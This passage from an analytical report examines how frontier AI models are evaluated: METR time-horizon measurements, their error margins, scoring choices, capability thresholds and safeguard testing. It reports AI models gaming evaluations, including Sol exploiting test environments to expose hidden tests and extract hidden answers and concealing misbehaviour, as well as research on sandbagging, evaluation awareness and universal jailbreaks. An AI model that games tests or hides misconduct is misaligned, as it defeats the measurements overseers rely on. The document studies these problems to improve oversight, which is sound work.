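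| Known error | How wrong could the score be? | There is no margin of error, or it covers both safe and dangerous levels |
| Headroom | Are some tasks too hard for current models? | Models of different ability get nearly the same score |
| Resistance to cheating and evaluation awareness | Did the model do the task, and would it act the same way outside a test? | Transcripts show shortcuts, or remarks about being in a test |
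| Reporting | Could another team check the result? | The report leaves out the model version, settings or sample questions |

METR's time horizon is a good measure to try these checks on because METR publishes its methods and many of its doubts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by how long tasks take a human expert. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

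METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. For each model, it fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With only two numbers to fit, a few odd results can change the horizon a lot.

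METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. So a long time horizon probably overstates how much of an engineer's job a model could take over. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because a real setting may offer methods that the testers never considered. For cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model hunts for hidden strings of text, test real attack skills or only puzzle-solving.

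Repeatability is also a problem. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, although the models had not changed. The old and new sets shared many tasks, so an entirely new set might have changed the estimates more. METR rightly retested models on the new set, but anyone comparing an old figure with a new one could mistake a change of tasks for progress.

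METR has done more than most to measure the error in its results. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also noisy. Correcting for this might lower frontier models' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction as large as 60% or none at all. Fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

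The oddest result was for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The curve became steeper because it was no longer fitted to a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks.

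These are large errors, but METR found and published them, and most reasonable alternatives stayed within its published margins. A test without a published margin could be just as wrong, and its readers wouldn't know by how much.

A benchmark can stop distinguishing between strong models before any of them scores 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise.

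The format of a test can hide progress in the same way. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks one right answer, and reported that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio asked for all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

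How much capability a test reveals depends heavily on how much the tester is prepared to spend. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling a score like this a lower-bound estimate. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where testers can measure it, because an attack that works once in fifty tries may still be cheap enough to matter.

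Testers can also take elicitation too far by refining their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. They may then find wording that works on those questions but few others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five for exploration, roughly 70–80% of the rest for tuning methods, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only.

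### Cheating and awareness of the test

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. A model might search for the answers online or disable a check that its code fails. The score is wrong whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

Cheating can change a result substantially. METR's first count of successes for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, it was about 6 hours. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before it publishes a figure.

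Testers can reduce cheating by cutting off internet access and isolating the test environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends scanning transcripts with a language model, provided that someone checks the scanner against human judgements. The scanner can still miss cheating, so a reader would want to know its error rate.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. The comparison of o3 checkpoints showed that a model's written reasoning about tests can change a great deal during training.

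Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, for sandbagging. It told the model in effect that a high score might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly in every version of the test. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The scores therefore don't show whether it would answer honestly if it didn't suspect a test. OpenAI presents the result with that caution.

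A transcript without such remarks wouldn't settle the question either, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers don't yet know how to measure this unstated awareness. Apollo reports both the model's behaviour and the signs that it suspected a test, which is about the best approach available at present.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a version METR calls "railfree", presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, its unedited written reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

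METR then began its usual time-horizon test, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same basic scaffold. In some tasks, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

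The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model would have failed every one of those tasks if it had worked honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

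The choice greatly affects the conclusion. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. A horizon of 270 hours would make it far more capable than any model METR had measured. That horizon would also be nine times as long as the longest task in the set, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

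METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The lowest figure comes closest to a lower bound, but its interval goes down to 5 hours, and accounting for any cheating METR failed to detect would lower the figure further.

The same kind of test had still worked seven months earlier, in November 2025, when METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The interval is wide, but all of it lies well within the range of METR's tasks, and METR could draw a conclusion from it. By February, METR (2026) was calling its enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated.

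Better access would probably not have made the Sol measurement reliable. METR had the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions and the unedited reasoning, and the reasoning may well have helped it spot cheating. But this access couldn't make up for the missing data from long tasks. METR would have needed longer tasks with fewer loopholes, and time to run them. An ordinary evaluation already takes it at least one to two weeks.

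METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

That is probably correct, but the evidence is weaker than a working test would have provided. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden departure from it, though detecting such departures is one of the main reasons to test a new model. METR's statement covered only the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach the lower High threshold for self-improvement either.

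METR also noticed that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had shared reports of similar incidents inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had caught these fairly obvious cases, because it suggested that they would catch worse ones too. In later models, fewer incidents might mean better behaviour or better concealment, and METR says an ordinary test before release can't show which.

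In the post, METR also discloses limits on its own independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What published reports leave out

METR's post is useful even though the measurement failed, because it shows how the figure changes with the scoring. Most reports give readers much less information.

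*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, a sample question and a measure of uncertainty. The developer should also state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead.

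STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test, so a bad test can get full marks. The grading is still valuable, because readers can only discover that a test is bad if they know how it worked.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before the standard existed, so they couldn't have written them to fit it. The reviewers asked each company's safety team to comment on the grades. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

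The last of these is the most serious gap. If a company doesn't say beforehand which score would change its mind, it can explain away any score afterwards. Companies could easily fill some other gaps by copying each other's practices. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores to compare them with, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

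A much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is general. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Most of the benchmarks in the audit are ordinary ones, but tests of dangerous abilities are often private, so outsiders have even less chance to compare their results.

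Standards for running tests, as opposed to reporting them, are also starting to appear. The most official is the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Besides its advice on elicitation and cheating, the guide tells testers to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, run each question several times, keep full logs, and check an AI grader against human judgements. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also advises against using a grader from the same family as the model being tested, because models tend to favour their own family's answers.

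The guide covers only automated tests of a model's answers. It leaves out tests of agents (models that work through long tasks with tools), attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and uplift studies. It says many of its practices also apply to agents. But the tests that matter most for a frontier release are largely the ones it leaves out, including METR's test of Sol.

### Whether to wait for better science

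People can conclude from tests in this state either that developers should be selective about outside assessment until the methods improve, or that the methods will improve only if outsiders keep using them.

The selective view draws mostly on the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't itself argue for waiting. Besides the shortage of qualified assessors, the Forum cites a lack of technical standards for tests of dangerous abilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. METR's assessment of Sol supports the concern, because METR is one of the most experienced assessors and still didn't get a usable measurement. METR's capacity is also limited, and its list of time horizons omits several important models. If an assessor spends two weeks on a test that can't produce a usable result, it can't spend that time on a better one.

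A weak test can also falsely reassure the public. If a developer announces that outsiders tested its model and found nothing alarming, people may conclude that the model is safe. In the invented example, that result would have lowered the chance that the model was dangerous only from 20% to 15%.

Those who favour more use of outside assessors can point out that the developer's own tests have the same weaknesses, so immature methods are a poor reason to rely on its staff alone. Barnett and Thiergart, among the harshest critics of these tests, still say that running them advances the science and helps testers get better at elicitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that its evaluations are partly a way to pilot arrangements for outside assessors.

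METR's record partly supports this view. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. In that time it enlarged its set of tasks, corrected its curve fitting and began reporting how much a result depends on cheating. Developers have changed their practice too. OpenAI now advises outside testers on how to get the best performance from its models, and has let METR and Apollo read reasoning traces since GPT-5.

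But the same record shows that practice isn't enough. METR's test measured the best models less well in June 2026 than seven months earlier, because the models improved faster than the tasks did. Someone has to pay people to write new tasks and work through them for comparison, because using an old test again won't produce longer tasks. METR also found some of its largest uncertainties by reanalysing existing results, which didn't require a new model. Other assessors can learn only from published work, which is a problem because few results have a second report to check them against.

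The evidence strongly supports being selective about using scarce staff and expensive tests, but only weakly supports being selective about whether to involve outsiders at all. Nobody has compared a developer that waited to involve them with one that didn't. Given what is known, the better policy is probably to keep involving outsiders but rely less on low scores.

A methodology review takes few resources, and a reviewer of METR's tasks might have noticed that none was long enough for a model like Sol. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that such a review can't catch problems that appear only when the test runs. Some loopholes appear only then, so assessors should also run a few tasks and read the transcripts before they commit to a full evaluation.

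In open-ended testing, an assessor explores the model freely. If they find a way to make it do something dangerous, the finding matters even if nobody knows the method's error rate. Finding nothing proves little, especially since assessors vary a lot in skill, but the developer can treat it as an unsuccessful search and continue with its mitigations.

Replication is less useful at this stage. A second team that repeats a flawed test exactly may catch a scoring mistake, but it will reproduce the flaw. A holistic review can do more if the reviewers ask how much of the conclusion depends on the test. For Sol, that question would have led them to the benchmark scores and the trend.

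The developer and the assessor should agree in writing, before the first test run, which results would raise an alarm and which, if any, would count as clearance. For many current tests, no score would count as clearance, so the developer should prepare its mitigations without waiting for the result.

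## How close the model is to a capability threshold

The worked example assumed a 20% chance that the released model would be over the threshold. At 1% or 90%, neither test would have been worth running. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of how close its model is to a threshold before it decides how much testing to pay for, and it has to base that estimate on evidence that costs less than the test.

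The distance is hard to measure because a threshold is usually a description in words. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They would also cross it if AI progress doubled in speed and seemed likely to speed up further, and automation had plausibly caused much of the change.

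Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress doesn't count as crossing it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to turn into something measurable. Each change in wording can put a model closer to the threshold or further from it, even if the model stays the same.

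### Estimating the distance before a full test

Most estimates start from the previous model. If a developer judged that model safe to release without special safeguards, and the new one scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the comparison may be enough without further testing. If the new model scores higher, the Frontier Model Forum says the need for more testing depends on how close the model may be to a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real-world ability. A modest gain is tolerable when the model is far from a threshold, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put it close, but near a threshold even a small gain could mean a significant increase in dangerous capability.

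The comparison can also fail when a model gains a new kind of ability. For instance, a model that takes a new type of input might help someone with laboratory work even if its general scores are below those of the best models. Experts on the relevant threat then have to judge whether the new ability removes an obstacle for an attacker.

Before training starts, the developer also knows roughly how much computing power, or compute, it plans to use. Some developers set a minimum number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and skip the full assessment for models below it. They make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Compute is easy to count, but a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from the same amount. "Effective compute" accounts for this by counting algorithmic improvements as extra compute. If a developer uses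 three times as much compute and makes its training three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

During training, inexpensive proxy tests can show whether the model is improving faster than expected. One proxy is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can calculate it on scientific writing before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. Some developers have also begun to split hard tasks into steps and give partial credit, which shows progress before the model can complete a whole task. A sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate, as is an unexpectedly low score, which may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

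These methods can rank models, but nobody knows how to turn their results into a reliable probability. According to the Forum, developers can't yet predict how a benchmark gain will translate into real-world ability, and early snapshots don't reliably predict how the finished model will perform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. An estimate that assumes smooth progress would be most wrong if that happened.

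Developers can allow for such errors with a safety margin, but they have struggled to say how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer for further scaling. Anthropic (2026) says in its history of the policy that its tests in one field were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. In October 2024, it replaced the number with a general duty to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect its models. An informal estimate is more honest than a precise figure that nobody can verify, but outsiders will find it harder to say that the margin was too small.

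The estimated distance then determines how much testing the developer does beyond benchmarks. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model has a specific skill that experts think an attacker lacks, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For a model near a threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, testers act out much of an attack, for example by running an uplift trial in which novices attempt a safe version of the work. Simulations cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess overall risk, rather than for every release.

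The type of danger also affects when assessment should start. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires a widely available model, so developers can assess that risk close to release. A model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do harm before release, as could one that a sophisticated attacker steals during training. If a model may be near a threshold for one of these earlier harms, the assessment should start sooner.

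### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

A comparison with the previous model becomes less useful over time, especially in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first frontier model to complete an attack on one simulated corporate network. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, met the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

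These are judgements by different companies about different tests, so they don't give a rate of progress. But the rate affects how quickly results become outdated. If the length of attack that the best models can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. A six-month-old result would then understate the best current models by a factor of 1.7 if the doubling time were eight months, and 2.8 if it were four. Small improvements also add up, so a developer's claim that a model is only slightly better than the last one is much less reassuring when the developer has said the same about four models in a row.

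The old model can also become more dangerous without retraining. The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks suggest that an attacker who spends more than the testers did may get further. Elicitation methods also tend to improve quickly after a release, so the Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or giving each result an expiry date. An expiry date is more useful to outside assessors because they can see when it has passed.

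### What prompts a new assessment

Anthropic's policy has changed its answer twice:

| Version | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| September 2023 (superseded) | Four times the effective compute, or three months since the last assessment |
| October 2024 (superseded) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements |
| July 2026 | Three to six months since the last risk report, or the release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

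A strict schedule can lead to weak evaluations. Anthropic dropped the three-month interval because it made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It once finished a round three days late, and says the delay let staff improve their elicitation and produced better results. Even so, some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

The current policy relies more on judgement. A developer can count months or compute, but the policy gives no number for "significantly more capable". Similarly, if Anthropic determines that a model used only by staff could pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, regardless of when staff started using the model. If the internal stage lasts only six weeks, as Mythos Preview's did,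 most of it could be over before the analysis is published.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to outside users. The first review is well timed because it comes before staff use a model that might act on its own. Reviews at these stages could still miss a model that crosses a threshold halfway through a long training run, although OpenAI also evaluates models during training.

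OpenAI's rules have been changing as well. The Decoder reported that the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework provided for automated tests that could keep up with frequent model updates, and let the company reopen an assessment when new data appeared. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Anyone planning an assessment should check which version is in force.

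### When a test can change the decision

The worked example offers a way to check the Frontier Model Forum's rule of thumb, which calls for targeted confirmation when a model is far from a threshold and adds robustness testing when the model is near or past it. The check changes only the starting probability that the model is over the threshold, with the same costs and error rates as before.

Mitigating early costs 12 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 12%. The early test matters only if its result can move the developer's estimate of that chance across 12%.

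| Chance before the early test | After an alarm | After an all-clear | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | None: release without mitigations either way |
| 5% | 16% | 1.9% | Mitigate only after an alarm |
| 20% | 47% | 8.6% | Mitigate only after an alarm |
| 50% | 78% | 27% | None: mitigate either way |
| 90% | 97% | 77% | None: mitigate either way |

The early test can change the decision only if the starting chance is between about 4% and 27%. It saves the most, 5.3 units, at a starting chance of 12%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. At 20%, it saves 2.4 units.

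The late test is more accurate, so it can change the decision even when the developer starts out more certain. If late mitigations cost 18, it can do so when the starting chance is between about 2% and 66%. The upper figure applies to a developer that can no longer mitigate early. A developer that still can should do so, rather than wait for the late test, once the starting chance passes about 42%, because early mitigation, at 12, then costs less on average than waiting.

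Near the threshold, these results support the Forum's rule. A test has the most influence there, so the developer should spend money on accuracy and on methods that fail in different ways from its own. Far below the threshold, another capability test is useful only if the developer's estimate of the distance is wrong. Targeted confirmation should therefore test that estimate by checking whether the comparison model was a fair choice, whether the proxy tests still distinguish between strong models, and whether the margin covers the likely error.

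The rule is less clear for a model past the threshold, because "robustness" includes both independent capability tests and attacks on the safeguards, and the attacks are more useful here. At a 90% chance, even an all-clear from the early test wouldn't justify removing the mitigations. But the example assumes that mitigations prevent the entire loss. If they prevented only 80% of it, the expected loss would still be 18, more than early mitigations cost. An assessor who finds that weakness can change the decision, so most of the effort should move to testing the mitigations.

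Some capability testing is still worthwhile after a model crosses a threshold if there is a higher one. The Decoder reports that a model at OpenAI's High level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level needs them during development. For a model clearly at the High level, capability testing is useful for finding out how close it is to Critical.

### Why near misses need replication

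Suppose a developer defines a capability threshold as a score of 50% on a test of 100 independent tasks, and its model scores 48%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one random set of tasks to another, is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 58%. A model with a true rate of 52%, which is over the threshold, would score 48% or lower about one time in four.

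To reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points, the developer would need about 1.96² × 0.48 × 0.52 / 0.02² tasks, or roughly 2,400. METR's full set has about 230. Specialists have to write each task and other people have to work through it for comparison, so a developer is unlikely to get 2,400 tasks for one threshold.

Replication suits results close to a threshold, but what assessors learn depends on what they repeat. If they run the same 100 tasks again, they may find a scoring error or learn how much the model's answers vary by chance. They won't learn how it would do on other tasks, because the original 100 may happen to be unusually easy or hard for it. Adding 100 new tasks would help, but the margin of error for all 200 would still be about 7 points. If many tasks are variations on one problem, the true margin is larger than the formula gives, because the tasks aren't independent.

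Replication is therefore a good way to discover that a near miss was a mistake, but it will rarely prove that a model is just below the pass mark. A developer can deal with the remaining doubt by setting the alarm lower than the pass mark. In the worked example, mitigating early is worthwhile once there is a 12% chance that the model's true rate is 50% or more. With 100 tasks and no strong belief beforehand, a score of about 44% means there is a 12% chance, so the alarm should go off there. With 2,400 tasks, the alarm could be closer to the pass mark, at about 49%. A developer that doesn't want to pay for more tasks can accept the lower alarm.

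This buffer covers only sampling error, not weak elicitation or a pass mark set in the wrong place, either of which could matter far more than 2 points.

### Treating an uncertain case as over the line

If testing can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can act as if it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and again with Mythos Preview, both times for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons.

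In the first case, Anthropic's rules pushed it in this direction. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, if it had put the stronger safeguards in place and confirmed with a further capability assessment that the model didn't need more. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough away, adding the safeguards was the obvious way to release it. This put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, which is right when tests are much better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out.

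For automated research, Anthropic handled the doubt differently. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. But it also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, having promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. A clear gain in capability over another model was a better trigger than the threshold because it is much easier to judge.

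OpenAI has acted on uncertain evidence too. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI said it planned to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. It said it was applying the same principle to Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and said this had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the classification. Since a Critical model needs safeguards during development, a developer that waits for certainty may complete much of the dangerous work without them.

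Precaution makes the most sense when mitigations cost little compared with the possible harm. In the worked example, raising the cost of early mitigations from 12 to 40 would raise their break-even probability from 12% to 40%. Real safeguards can be expensive. Constantin estimates the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. When a result is doubtful, companies will probably be quicker to add a filter than to stop a training run.

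A precautionary classification also leaves the model's true ability unknown, which makes it harder to judge later models by comparison. If a new model performs about as well as one that Anthropic neither cleared nor found dangerous, the similarity doesn't show that either model is safe without safeguards. It can still support using the same safeguards again, if they worked and the developer applies them in the same way.

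### Who checks the estimate

All these methods give a lot of power to whoever estimates how close the model is to a threshold, which is normally the developer. A developer that judges its model to be far from every threshold can also conclude that outsiders have little to add, and if the estimate is wrong, it has excluded the people most likely to notice.

Anthropic's current policy shows the problem with requiring outside review only after a company decides that its own model has crossed a threshold. The policy aims for outside review of risk reports in general, but requires a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, which is one of the most demanding in the policy. Until Anthropic reaches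 that conclusion, nobody outside the company has to check its reasoning.

Anthropic has some safeguards against a self-serving estimate. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request an outside review whether or not the company thinks a model has crossed the threshold. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk report. These checks could catch a careless or dishonest estimate, but they depend on people inside the company or its governance to raise concerns.

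Critics have complained about the freedom these frameworks leave developers. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the February 2026 rewrite. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's 2025 framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in the company's system cards. A system card usually comes out with the model, too late for an outsider to argue for more testing before release.

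Developers have the best information about their own models, and Anthropic's experience shows that a rigid schedule can make tests worse. These are good reasons not to demand a full outside assessment every three months, but they apply only weakly to a short outside review of the developer's estimate of how close the model is to the threshold. Such a review needs only the predecessor's results, the proxy scores, the training plan and the reasoning behind the safety margin.

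Even a small chance of a bad estimate can justify that review. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model is over the threshold, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its method is flawed and the real figure is 20%. The combined chance is 2.9%, which is just high enough to justify running the late test on every such model, and the expected loss is about 2.5. If a reviewer could tell the developer which figure was right, the developer would need the late test only for the 20% cases, and the expected loss would fall to about 1.6. A real reviewer would make mistakes and cost money, so the benefit would be smaller.

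The trigger for this review shouldn't depend on the estimate the review is meant to check. A fixed interval, a set increase in compute or a record score on a public benchmark would all work, because outsiders can check them or the developer can at least measure them. Reviewers could also pick a few models at random from those the developer considers far from a threshold and test them in full. If one turned out to be close, the developer would have reason to doubt its other estimates. Until someone outside has checked an estimate, it is safer to assume the model is near the threshold.

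## Whether the mitigations are new

A developer can know what its model can do without knowing whether its safeguards will work. Once a model passes a threshold, outside assessors should shift their effort towards the safeguards, and how much testing these need depends largely on how new they are. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a developer introduces a new mitigation, and lists this separately from closeness to a threshold.

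A new mitigation has no record of use. If a filter has only run inside the company, it has mostly been tested against attacks that its designers could imagine. A year of screening customers' conversations exposes a filter to many attacks they never thought of and gives staff time to repair it.

Designers also tend to share assumptions, which can make several safeguards fail together. To use invented numbers, suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a separate filter catches 90% of those the model would answer. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get through. But if the same team trained both on the same list of dangerous topics, a request about a topic that isn't on the list may pass both, and up to 10% could get through. The team may not notice, because it will probably take its test questions from that list too.

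### Three degrees of novelty

Mitigations are least novel when a developer applies a known measure to a similar model. Assessors can then start with regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that they still fail, and spend a few days looking for new ones. OpenAI ran regression tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's safety training also used new techniques, so old attacks alone wouldn't have been a sufficient test.

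A known mitigation needs more assessment when it is used in a new setting. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers it already ran on its models to cover much more of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected determined attacks on these safeguards because criminals could profit from what the model can do. The company's experience with classifiers was useful, but much of it came from narrower filters on less capable models. Outside assessors should spend most of their time on the topics and uses that are new.

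The most novel mitigations are new kinds of measure, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October 2026 assessment of this method on protein models that anyone can download. The filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone fine-tuned the model afterwards. Assessors who had only tested refusals might have spent weeks writing clever prompts without trying to retrain the model. Assessors may therefore need time to develop a new kind of test when the measure is new.

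Past tests of a familiar mitigation can also become outdated when attackers improve. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards whatever the user asks. If a filter's clean record predates such a technique, the developer should test the filter again.

Developers have a reason to call a mitigation familiar, because doing so shortens the testing. An assessor can ask which past attacks would fairly test the mitigation on this model. If nobody can name any, the developer should treat the mitigation as new.

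### From a design on paper to a released product

| Stage | What assessors need | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The safety argument, a description of each safeguard, and the rules on what it should block | Almost anything, including whether to build it |
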